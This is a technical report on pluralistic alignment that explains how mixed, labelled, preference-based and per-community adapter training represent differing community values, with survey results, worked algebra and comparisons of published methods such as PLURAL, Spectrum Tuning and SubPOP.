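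To find out how common this problem is, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and chose among four answers. For most requests, the answers varied along one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Three of the four answers represented the two ends and the middle of a scale, and the fourth was a default answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

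People in every country varied widely on both scales. The 21 language models, answering the same requests in English, clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each scale as a boundary and found that only 41 per cent of people fell on the models' side of both. This figure excludes choices of the default answer, which Americans picked 61 per cent of the time and Indians 35 per cent. Many people were evidently content with the default answer when it was available. Even with those choices included, a substantial share of people in each country leaned towards survival values.

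The survey also found that the two scales did not separate countries on these everyday requests, and that nearly all the disagreement was within countries. A Brazilian model and an Indian model trained on such choices might be much alike, and each might average away the disagreement among its own people. PLURAL's classifier could tell countries apart because the underlying questions concern subjects such as family, work and obedience. Dividing people by nationality may therefore make sense only for some questions.

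Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling the same model several times with some randomness, which changes the words more than the values. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four such answers included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time and a survival-oriented one 30 per cent of the time. They propose negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. To do this, they ask one model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values. This raised the two figures to 60 and 53 per cent.

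They then tested whether training could use the difference. They prepared three sets of candidate answers to the opening prompts from PRISM. A judge model picked the answer in each set that best fitted a chosen value, and the researchers trained Llama models on these picks. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each figure is how often the judge rated the trained model above the original at expressing the value, so 50 per cent means training had no effect.

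| Value to be learned | Repeated samples from one model | PRISM's original answers from 21 models | Deliberately different answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

One model that tried to vary its answers was more useful than 21 models that did not. The same judge chose the training answers and marked the results, but it did so for all three columns, so this can't easily explain the gap between them. Zhang and colleagues concede that they showed the benefit on only two scales of value, and that it might be smaller for other kinds of disagreement.

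The experiment also included a model that received ten of the chosen answers in its prompt and no training. For survival values, the smaller Llama had a win rate of only 43 per cent even when prompted with the deliberately varied examples, against 81 per cent after training on the same kind of data. A prompted model can therefore be a poor guide to what a single trained model could do. A comparison could also mislead if a researcher trained both designs on repeated samples. The designs might then score the same because neither had any disagreement to learn.

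### Text that communities wrote themselves

People who write partisan news and forum posts don't choose from a fixed set of answers, so their text preserves the subjects their community chooses to raise and the arguments its members find persuasive. Surveys and ratings can't capture either. This is why *Modular Pluralism* could build its community models from news and social media without recruiting anyone.

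Gaps in this kind of text are harder to see because no one drew a sample. A newspaper contains what its editors print, which may differ from what its readers believe, and a forum contains only the opinions of those who post. Authors seldom give their age, education or country, so a developer often can't check who is missing. The text also lacks the rejected replies that DPO needs, though votes on competing comments can sometimes supply them. *Synthia* (2025) builds invented personas from open social media posts. It reports that the resulting populations match real distributions of opinion more closely, but cautions that they reproduce whatever patterns the posts contain.

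The sources can also complement one another. Survey data is the best guide to how common a view is, but a forum may be the only place to learn how the people who hold it defend it.

### Labelling, sampling and holding data back

Developers should keep the group labels and an anonymous code for each person, even before they choose a design. They will need the labels either to condition a single model or to divide the data among community models, and they can't restore them after merging the ratings. Keeping several labels per person helps, since country may matter less than age or religion for a given question.

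Developers should sample within groups. A proportional sample of 100 people contains about five members of a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, which is too few to estimate the group's views. Developers can therefore recruit extra members of small groups and give each of them less weight when estimating the views of the whole population. They should also check how much data each group has. After Agarwal and colleagues filtered Community Alignment for their experiments, India had 53,988 training rows and Brazil had 32,648. The effect of a gap that large could be mistaken for a difference between cultures or designs.

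Holding back random rows is a weak test for generated data. PLURAL contains five scenarios for each respondent and group of questions. If a developer set aside 5 per cent of the triplets at random, nearly all of them would be based on the same person's answers to the same questions as other triplets in the training set. Holding back all the data from some respondents avoids this, and holding back whole groups of questions tests whether the model learned a general outlook or only particular answers. The test questions should also come from a different survey. A model trained on PLURAL would have an unfair advantage on GlobalOpinionQA, because both draw on the World Values Survey.

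The hardest test is to hold back an entire community's data from training. A single model can still try to answer for that community from a description of it, whereas a system of community models has to use models of similar groups or the main model.

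## Training one model on mixed persona data

A developer with examples from many groups can train one model on all of them in two ways. She can mix the examples without labeling whose view each one expresses, or she can include the group or a description of the person in the model's input beside each question. The two models learn different things, although papers often describe both methods as training on diverse data and both produce a single set of weights. Simple algebra is enough to work out how the models will differ before training either one.

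### Mixing the examples without labels

Suppose group g supplies a share w_g of the training examples, and its members give answer y to question x with probability p_g(y | x). An unlabelled model has only one set of probabilities, q(y | x), for everybody. Its average cross-entropy loss is

L(q) = −Σ_g w_g Σ_y p_g(y | x) log q(y | x) = −Σ_y p̄(y | x) log q(y | x), where p̄ = Σ_g w_g p_g.

The loss depends on the groups only through the weighted average of their distributions, p̄. It equals H(p̄) + KL(p̄‖q), where H is entropy and q is the model's distribution. Only the second term depends on the model, and that term is zero when q = p̄, so the model minimizes the loss by reproducing the mixture. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves the same thing for the reward models used in RLHF.

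In the earlier worked example, community 1 is 60 per cent of the population and answers A 90 per cent of the time, while community 2 answers A 20 per cent of the time. An unlabelled model trained on a proportional sample learns to answer A 62 per cent of the time, whoever is asking. More data won't correct this flattening, because answering A 62 per cent of the time is optimal under the training objective.

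The model weights each community by its share of the dataset, which may differ from its share of the population. If a developer collected equal numbers of examples from the two communities, the model would learn to answer A 55 per cent of the time. Recruiting extra members of small groups therefore distorts the answers of a model trained without group labels, unless the developer reweights the examples to match each group's share of the population.

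Some questions contain clues about who is asking. The model can use them, and the best answer becomes Σ_g P(g | x) p_g(y | x), which weights each group's answers by the probability that the writer belongs to that group. If the wording makes it 90 per cent likely that the writer belongs to community 2, the model should answer A 27 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27). Persona data in which the user mentions her job, church or town is therefore partly labelled, even if the developer never added a label. A bare question about car-free streets contains few clues.

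### Putting the group in the input

With the group in the input, the loss becomes

L(q) = −Σ_g w_g Σ_y p_g(y | x) log q(y | x, g).

Each group now has its own term, and the minimum is at q(y | x, g) = p_g(y | x). The model can answer A 90 per cent of the time for community 1 and 20 per cent for community 2. The shares w_g no longer affect this optimum as long as none is zero, so a developer can oversample small groups freely.

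The label lowers the best achievable loss by H(p̄) − Σ_g w_g H(p_g). In the example, the reduction is 0.96 − 0.57 = 0.39 bits per answer. It is zero on a question where the groups agree. A developer with survey data can calculate it for each question before training to find out which labels carry any information about values.

All of this describes an optimum that a real model with limited data may not reach. Each label also covers a pool of people, so a minority within a labelled group is in the same position that community 2 was in before. A model that has seen only labelled questions also isn't trained to handle unlabelled ones. Removing the label from a fraction of the training examples would fix this, because the model would learn the mixture for unlabelled questions and the group's distribution for labelled ones.

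A community model has the same optimum as a single model given that community's label, since training on one group's data alone amounts to fixing the label. The optimum is therefore no reason to prefer many models to one, but the two approaches could differ in how they learn from finite data. Sharing weights might help the single model learn about a group with few examples from what it has in common with other groups, or it might make the model learn less of what distinguishes them.

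The label can also be a vector instead of a word. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) learn a vector for each value group and add it to the vector that represents the text. They also penalise the model when its average prediction for a group differs from that group's actual answers. Their model classifies and scores text, but the same principle applies to models that write it. Other researchers identify the group by giving the model a few of the group's answers.

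### Training on preferences

Preference optimisation changes the result. Suppose each person in the example prefers the answer they would have given. Under the usual reward model, people choose A over B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. A wins 62 per cent of the pooled comparisons, so the learned reward gap is ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49.

Training then raises the expected reward while charging the model for moving away from its starting point, π_ref. A setting called β fixes the price of moving. The best policy is

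π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(y)/β).

DPO aims at the same policy. A lower β makes the trained model favour the majority answer more strongly. If the starting model is equally likely to answer A or B, the trained model answers A 62 per cent of the time with β = 1, 73 per cent with β = 0.5 and 99 per cent with β = 0.1.

Adding labels doesn't remove this effect. The reward gap is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for community 1 and ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39 for community 2, so with β = 0.1, the model almost always answers A for community 1 and almost never does for community 2.

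| Training | How often community 1 gets A | How often community 2 gets A |
|---|---|---|
| Real answers of each community | 90% | 20% |
| Cross-entropy, no labels | 62% | 62% |
| Cross-entropy, with labels | 90% | 20% |
| Preference optimisation, no labels (β = 0.1) | 99% | 99% |
| Preference optimisation, with labels (β = 0.1) | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

The last row shows the caricature from the earlier example. A developer who wants the model to give each group's answers in their true proportions should either train with cross-entropy or measure the distances within each group after preference optimisation. The last row may be good enough for a developer who only wants each user to get the most common answer in her own group.

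### Pooled preferences as an election

With only two possible answers, pooled comparisons favour the majority's choice. With more than two, the result is less obvious. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when something that affects people's choices, such as who they are, is missing from the reward model's input. They call it hidden context. They prove that the reward model then ranks answers by a voting rule known as the Borda count:

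BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b p(a, b),

where A is the set of possible answers and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which people prefer a to b. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

In the hypothetical city, 50 per cent of residents put broad expansion first, 30 per cent exemptions and 20 per cent current access. Suppose exemptions are everyone else's second choice, and the 30 per cent prefer current access to expansion without exemptions. Broad expansion then ties with each of the other options, while exemptions beat current access by 80 to 20. If comparing an option with itself counts as a half, the scores are 0.5 for broad expansion, 0.6 for exemptions and 0.4 for current access. A model that maximises this reward will always recommend exemptions, the first choice of only 30 per cent of residents. That may be a good compromise for the city, but the model's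 answers no longer show that half the residents preferred broad expansion.

The Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit each from reading about the grants and 20 per cent gain 10, the average user gains 1.2 units. Yet 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving the grants out, so the chatbot learns not to mention them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. Ratings on a sliding scale, like those in PRISM, preserve some of the missing information, although people use such scales differently.

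They also offer a way to detect the problem. Their reward model predicts a spread of possible rewards for each answer instead of one number. They tried it on a dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The answer's text explained 89 per cent of the variation in reward when they trained on the helpfulness half alone, 77 per cent on the harmlessness half alone, and 53 per cent on both together. A developer whose data has lost its group labels could use the same measurement to learn that information is missing, though it would not restore the labels.

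Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower limit on how badly a single pooled reward must serve a group. The limit rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. They also measured the effect by having GPT-4 simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted one group's choices 70 per cent of the time. Its accuracy for that group fell to 49 per cent, about chance, when the other group had twice as many users, and to 42 per cent when it had ten times as many. Over the same range, accuracy for the other group rose from 67 to 72 per cent. The simulated groups were small and probably more consistent than real people, so accuracy may fall at a different rate with real users.

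Chakraborty and colleagues' impossibility result shows that one reward cannot serve every group if it has no information about who is asking. The result doesn't apply to a single model that receives the user's group in its input, so it isn't a reason to prefer community models over that kind of model.

Their remedy uses a single model and needs no labels. The algorithm assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best explains their choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the language model, at each step improving it for the group it currently serves worst. In one test, GPT-4 rated the resulting answers better than the starting model's 57.5 per cent of the time on one group's criteria and 60 per cent on the other's. With a single reward model trained on ten-to-one data, the figures were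 55 and 45 per cent.

This works best when one answer can satisfy everyone. In an experiment with film reviews, 80 per cent of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long positive reviews, while the new method produced short positive ones. No answer to the streets question would satisfy both a resident who wants the cars gone and one who wants them to stay, and a model that can't tell the two residents apart can only offer a compromise.

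### A small model trained without labels

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, a small workshop study, Jo (2026) tested unlabelled cross-entropy training almost exactly as the algebra describes it. Jo trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 70 per cent of the 1,506 questions in OpinionQA, with the whole sample's distribution of answers as the target. Jo measured Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it must move along the answer scale. Mistaking "very likely" for "somewhat likely" therefore adds less to the distance than mistaking it for "very unlikely".

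The mean distance was 0.22 for the original model across the dataset and 0.13 for the trained model on test questions. But much of this improvement did not require knowledge of public opinion. Raising the temperature by the same amount for every question, which only makes the model less confident, reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, slightly better than training, but this requires knowing the right answers in advance.

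Jo also trained on one topic at a time and tested on the others. Nearly every combination improved, but by different amounts. Training on questions about politics or COVID helped most with trust in institutions, and training on questions about AI and large technology companies helped most with the culture around technology. Questions on these pairs of topics probably overlap, so this is weaker evidence that the model learned a general outlook.

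The training had side effects that are hard to explain. The model trained on OpinionQA did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its ordinary conversation seemed unchanged. A second model, trained on open-ended answers from the game show *Family Feud*, did better on MMLU but told jokes without punchlines and left about one story in three unfinished. Its training task was also much harder. The distance between its answers and the human answers fell by only 7 percentage points on test questions, and for a fifth of those questions none of its answers matched a human answer.

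### Naming the group in survey questions

Jo's model has one answer for everybody. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, add the group. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, each with the answers of 22 groups of Americans defined by traits such as region, education, party or religion. The prompt names one group, for example people who live in the South, and the researchers train the model to minimise

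L(θ) = average over questions and groups of KL(people's answers ‖ model's answers).

This is the labelled cross-entropy loss from above, apart from a constant. The divergence in this direction heavily penalises the model for giving little probability to an answer that many people chose. Suh and colleagues train one LoRA adapter for all groups, so the result is a single pluralistic model in this report's terms.

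The test used OpinionQA, whose questions come from surveys left out of training. The table compares each trained model with the best of four ways of prompting the same model. A model that gave every option equal probability would score 0.178, and two random samples from the same group of people would differ by about 0.031.

| Model | Distance with the best prompt | Distance after training | Reduction |
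|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 39% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 32% |

The smallest trained model's answers were closer to the public's than those of the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. Results were similar on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. More data would probably help, but with diminishing returns. Training on a random quarter of the data gave about three quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07.

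They also tested groups that the model had never seen in training, and found that leaving a group out made little difference. On average, training closed 46.7 per cent of the gap between the prompted 7-billion-parameter Llama and the sampling limit for the 22 training groups, compared with 44.7 per cent for four unseen age groups and 43.1 per cent for the other unseen groups.

This is encouraging, but a model could get closer to every American group just by getting closer to Americans in general. Suh and colleagues therefore named one education group in the prompt and compared the model's answers with those of another group. Among real people, disagreement grows with the difference in schooling. The trained model's answers followed this pattern and the untrained model's did not, so the label does affect the trained model's answers, even though its training data included only two of the six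 education levels. Training the same model on the same survey results without the group names could show how much of the improvement comes from the label.

The unseen groups were also a fairly easy test. They were all American, and the model's pretraining data will have included a lot of text about young, old and college-educated people. A small religious community that seldom appears in web text would be a harder test. Suh and colleagues leave open how well the method works for groups defined by several traits, such as young conservative women, and how well it works when opinions change.

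### Describing a group by its answers

If a group has no familiar name, or its name mostly calls up stereotypes, a developer can describe it by showing the model some of its answers. In the 60/40 example, suppose a stranger has already answered other questions on which the two communities divide in the same way. Before the model sees any of those answers, its best estimate of the chance that she will answer A is 62 per cent. If it sees that she answered B once, the chance that she belongs to community 2 rises from 40 to 84 per cent, and the estimate falls to 31 per cent. After a second B, the estimate falls to 22 per cent, close to the 20 per cent it would be if the model were told she belonged to community 2.

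Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, train a model to make this kind of inference. They leave the language model alone and add a separate module, a small transformer, that all groups share. The language model turns each question and possible answer into an embedding. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random.
2. Split its survey results at random into context and targets.
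3. Give the module the context with the group's preferences attached, and the targets without them.
4. Update the module according to how well it predicts the missing preferences.

Because the group changes every time, the module has to learn how some opinions predict others rather than memorise any one group's opinions. For a new group, it needs a small set of that group's answers but no further training. The module is a transformer without the usual part that records word order, so shuffling the examples doesn't change the prediction.

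On survey questions, the method beat the strongest alternative by an average of 7.1 per cent across 22 American groups and 8.4 per cent across 14 countries. The alternatives included fine-tuning a separate model for each group and training a separate reward model for each. Learning across groups therefore seems to help when each group has little data, an advantage that proponents of a single model expect from shared weights. The module only scores answers, so a developer who wanted a chatbot that writes from a group's standpoint would still have to use those scores to choose among the language model's drafts or to train the language model. Zhao and colleagues measured success on multiple-choice surveys.

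### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, apply the same idea to the language model itself and to text of any kind. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many record how individual people differ, for example in their survey answers or their ratings of chatbots. Others are collections of interchangeable texts, such as poems in one form, or draws from a known random process. Each training sequence comes from one person or one process, and the procedure is simple:

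1. Write a description of the person or task at the top of the sequence.
2. Add several examples from that source in random order, each with an output and, where one is needed, an input such as the survey question.
3. Leave out the description in a fifth of the sequences, so that the model also learns to work from examples alone.
4. Calculate the cross-entropy loss on the outputs only. The model gets no credit for predicting the description or the questions.
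5. Go through the data once.

The model must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits the description, in realistic proportions. Each later output lets it narrow its prediction, as in the example of the stranger. The outputs are shuffled because the order of someone's survey answers carries no information about her. The model sees the data only once because with repetition it starts to memorise the answers, and then assigns too much probability to those that happened to be in the sample.

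Before testing the method, Sorensen and colleagues measured how ordinary post-training affects steering. They compared pretrained models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with the makers' own instruction-tuned versions. Each model received a description and some examples and had to predict the next answer. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those gains were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction tuning trains for. On eight tests of general ability, the tuned versions usually matched or beat the pretrained ones. They could still learn from examples in the prompt, but they had trouble using them to override strong expectations.

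The researchers then took one pretrained model from each family, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, trained it further, and tested it on data from sources they had held back. On multiple-choice tasks, the newly trained models were significantly more accurate than the pretrained ones in 3 comparisons, tied in 10 and worse in 2. On free-text tasks, which measured how well the models predicted people's actual words, nearly all the results were ties. A developer who only needs to predict a person's next answer would do about as well with a pretrained model and examples in its prompt.

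Retraining improved the models' probabilities more than their accuracy. For example, when Gemma predicted individual answers to the World Values Survey, the retrained, pretrained and instruction-tuned versions were right 42.6, 42.1 and 40.4 per cent of the time, but their losses were 1.36, 1.50 and 4.10. The instruction-tuned version's loss was so much higher because it was far more confident when it was wrong. If these figures use natural logarithms, the retrained version typically gave the person's real answer a probability of about 26 per cent, the pretrained version 22 per cent and the instruction-tuned version less than 2 per cent.

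Sorensen and colleagues made 21 comparisons between their method and pretrained models on matching a whole population's answers. Their method did better in 10, tied in 10 and did worse in 1. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence on GlobalOpinionQA, where lower is better.

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
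| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

These figures make the pretrained models look better than they were in one respect, because the researchers considered only the probability that a model gave to valid answers. Without examples, the pretrained models gave about half of their probability to other text. After Spectrum Tuning, more than 90 per cent went to valid answers. The retrained models also did better when the models generated 100 responses to prompts with many correct answers. Given only a description, they produced an average of 37 distinct valid responses, compared with 12 for the instruction-tuned models and 6 for the pretrained models.

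The researchers also varied the training recipe. Calculating the loss on only the last output of each sequence raised the average divergence from 0.069 to 0.103, because the model then had no practice at answering from a description alone. Training instead on ordinary tasks with one right answer raised it to 0.111, but that dataset was only a tenth of the size. An equally small sample of the original data gave a divergence of 0.086, so both the type and the amount of data mattered.

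Another variation started from the instruction-tuned models, whose average divergence was 0.228. Training reduced this to 0.069, the same as when starting from pretrained models. At least on these tests, this training can reverse the narrowing that comes with ordinary post-training, which matters to developers who have only a finished chat model's weights.

The retrained models are generally worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability, and they often ignore precise instructions such as a limit of five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that being the best chat assistant and representing a range of people may be fundamentally in tension. If so, a single model may not do both well, even with perfect labels, and developers would need to keep separate models for the two jobs or combine the models when generating an answer.

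## Training a separate adapter for each community

A developer can train a separate adapter for each community on a shared base model, instead of training one set of weights to tell the communities apart. The training examples don't need community labels, because the choice of adapter already identifies the community. Both methods are meant to produce the same answers for each community, but in practice separately trained models have differed from one another much less than the communities they represent.

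### From a list of communities to a set of adapters

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the communities.
2. Freeze one base model, so that every adapter starts from the same place.
3. Train one adapter on each community's data, with the same method and settings for all.
4. Test each adapter on its own community and on the others.

*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) divides people by region. Dividing them by language would be convenient because text already comes sorted that way, but English speakers don't share one set of values, and a single culture can span several languages, as in the Nordic countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes OpinionGPT, for which Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik trained eleven adapters on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each for a group defined by geography, politics, gender or age. These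 groups overlap, so someone has to decide which adapter should represent an elderly conservative woman, who belongs to at least three of them.

The training target matters as much as the grouping. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) trained 22 country-specific adapters on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a separate adapter for each country in each of six datasets, so one country could have several. Some of the survey results were turned into one correct answer per country, which the paper notes compresses the disagreement within a country into a single label. An adapter trained this way would learn to give its community's most common answer every time, which is the caricature described earlier.

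Testing adapters on other communities' opinions is easy to skip, but it helps show whether each adapter has learned something specific to its own community. Suppose an adapter trained on Indian data matches Indian opinion better than the base model does. Training may have taught the model something about India, or only made it more traditional in general. In the second case, an adapter trained on Brazilian data would match Indian opinion about as well.

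### PLURAL's country models

Agarwal and colleagues trained adapters for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe on the survey-based triplets described earlier. They used DPO with β = 0.1 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model. They trained each adapter for one pass over its country's examples, which took fewer than 600 updates.

They tested the adapters on the GLOBE dilemmas introduced earlier, with GPT-5 Mini as the judge. One dilemma asks whether bonuses should reward merit or be equal for everyone. It belongs to the dimension called performance orientation, on which a score of 1 strongly favours harmony and belonging, while a 7 strongly favours competition and demanding targets. Each of the nine dimensions has 100 dilemmas, and the error for a country is

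error = (1/9) Σ_d |model's average score on dimension d − country's score on dimension d|.

GLOBE's questions, respondents and format all differ from the training data, so an adapter can't do well by memorising survey answers. But GLOBE surveyed middle managers, who may not hold the same values as the rest of their country.

Training reduced the error by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India), a statistically significant improvement in all five countries. Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the error by only 1.4 to 6.3 per cent, which was not significant. Putting the country's nine GLOBE scores in the prompt gave the model the target figures, but its answers were often no closer to them than before.

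How much an adapter helps depends on the base model. Brazilian adapters reduced the error by 6.7 per cent for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and by 6.0 per cent for one with 14 billion. Agarwal and colleagues reused their Llama settings for these models, so settings chosen for Qwen might reduce the error further.

On average across the five countries, the Llama adapters improved on seven of the nine dimensions, including attitudes to hierarchy, assertiveness and planning for the future. They got worse on humane orientation and barely changed on gender egalitarianism. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that existing safety training may limit change on gender, because matching some countries' values would mean endorsing unequal rights to work.

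They also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which answer was more typical of values commonly held in their country, without telling them which model wrote each one.

| Probability of choosing the PLURAL model | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the original model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Against a model trained on Community Alignment | 0.62 | 0.52 | not tested | 0.57 |

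The preference over the original model was significant overall, though the Brazilian result alone was not. In the comparison with Community Alignment training, only the Indian result was significant. The researchers chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary requests. Most evaluators were young men. Of the 68 Indians, 53 were men and 52 were under 30.

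### Separate weights, similar values

The same experiments also produced evidence against separate adapters. Agarwal and colleagues used their error formula to measure how far apart the five countries are on GLOBE and how far apart the five adapted models are. The average distance was 0.494 between two countries and 0.089 between two adapted models, so the models differed from one another only about 18 per cent as much as the countries did.

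The original model's error for India was 1.304, and the Indian adapter reduced it to 0.943. Another country's adapter at the average distance from the Indian one would have an error for India of at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032, so it would achieve at least three quarters of the improvement without having seen any Indian data. Most of what the Indian adapter learned is therefore probably shared by all five adapters. Its remaining error is also nearly twice the typical distance between two of these countries' survey scores, so another country's scores would probably match India's better than the Indian adapter's do.

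Part of the explanation may lie in DPO. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that favours neither answer, the formula from the previous section turns a 60 per cent majority into 98 per cent and a 90 per cent majority into almost 100. DPO therefore exaggerates differences between countries whose majorities disagree and nearly erases differences between countries whose majorities agree. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, which uses cross-entropy, kept more of the variation, 23 per cent after one pass through the data and 30 per cent after two. The gain from the second pass suggests that the adapters were also undertrained.

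The test may have hidden some differences because the model always chose the most probable word at each step. A model that would recommend equal bonuses 60 per cent of the time and one that would do so 90 per cent of the time could give the same answer. The 18 per cent figure also comes from comparing a judge's scores for written advice with managers' questionnaire scores, and real people's advice might vary less between countries than their questionnaires do. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that current training methods only partly preserve the differences in their dataset. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) also reports a trade-off between cultural alignment and diversity, in tests based on the World Values Survey.

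### Models that speak the language but keep American values

Many countries are building regional or "sovereign" language models. These are usually complete models rather than swappable adapters, but developers often make them similarly, by further training a general model on text in local languages. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by three of PLURAL's four authors, tested whether this works by comparing six models built for India with six global ones.

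They first placed the models on the two World Values Survey scales described earlier. When the questions didn't mention India, every Indian model was further from India than the United States is. Sarvam-M, the closest of them, came closer to India with some other prompts, but the Mistral model it was built on was closer still.

The researchers then took 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans differ and subtracted each model's similarity to American opinion from its similarity to Indian opinion. Three of the Indian models were significantly closer to American opinion, and the others were about equally close to both. One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indians, 30 per cent said it would be very good and 17 per cent said very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 per cent, compared with 63 per cent of Americans who chose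 that answer. When the questions were in Hindi, only two models were closer to Indian opinion, and the difference was slight.

Models sometimes lost knowledge of India during regional training. In three of four comparisons, the Indian version answered fewer questions about Indian culture correctly than its base model. On 29 scenarios about Indian etiquette, Sarvam-M was right 35 per cent of the time and its base model 61 per cent. For example, Sarvam-M answered that passing the salt with only the left hand is acceptable in India, though many Indians consider it disrespectful.

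The same problem appeared when 115 Indians wrote short essays, some with suggestions from a model. For essays about a favourite food or public figure, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant chose Indian Independence Day as a favourite festival, the model suggested a barbecue. When told that the user was Indian, it suggested Indian foods and festivals, but its descriptions of them were still generic or exotic.

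The researchers suspect that the training data is the cause. Nearly all the Indian models learned to follow instructions from examples translated from English, or from local data that was tiny compared with the base model's pretraining data. Training on American advice translated into Hindi can teach a model the language without teaching it Indian values. They didn't test this explanation directly, but an experiment by Jinnai, described in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, supports it. A model trained on English text with Japanese moral norms matched Japanese morality better than one trained on Japanese text with Western norms. A community that wants its own model therefore needs data that records its judgements, in any language.

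### How much data a community needs

A small community may not have enough data to train an adapter well. A random-effects model, which is a simple statistical model, illustrates the trade-off but is not evidence about language models.

Suppose there are many communities, and the share of people who answer A varies between them around an overall average μ, with standard deviation τ. A developer has answers from n people in each community, and a single answer has variance σ². With enough communities, she knows μ almost exactly. She can estimate each community's share in three ways:

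- **Separately**, from that community's n answers alone. The expected squared error is σ²/n, which is large when n is small.
- **With a full pool**, by using μ for every community. The expected squared error is τ², however much data she collects.
- **With partial pooling**, by giving the community's own average a weight w and the overall average a weight 1 − w. The expected squared error is w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ².

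The best weight is w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n), which gives an error of 1/(n/σ² + 1/τ²). This error is always smaller than both σ²/n and τ².

An evenly split yes-or-no question has variance σ² = 0.25. If τ = 0.1, communities typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points. Separate estimates and the full pool are then equally accurate when 0.25/n = 0.01, which means n = 25. The table gives the square roots of the expected errors, in percentage points.

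| People per community | Separate | Full pool | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.4 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| 25 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 2.4 |

The break-even point depends heavily on how much the communities differ. It falls to about six people if τ is 0.2 and rises to 100 if τ is 0.05. A developer might therefore reasonably pool data on how to write a polite letter but keep separate data on whether children should be obedient, where communities are likely to differ more.

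Partial pooling pulls the estimates for unusual communities toward the overall average, and the average error doesn't show this bias. With 25 people per community, the best weight on a community's own data is one half, so a community that is really 10 points above average gets an estimate that is, on average, only 5 points above. The bias is largest for small communities with unusual views.

An adapter starts from the base model, so with little data or training it stays close to the base model's views. This resembles partial pooling, except that the base model's views may be quite different from the average of the communities. If the base model leans American, every undertrained adapter will lean American too. A developer could try to avoid this by first training one adapter on all the communities' data and then using it as the starting point for each community's adapter.

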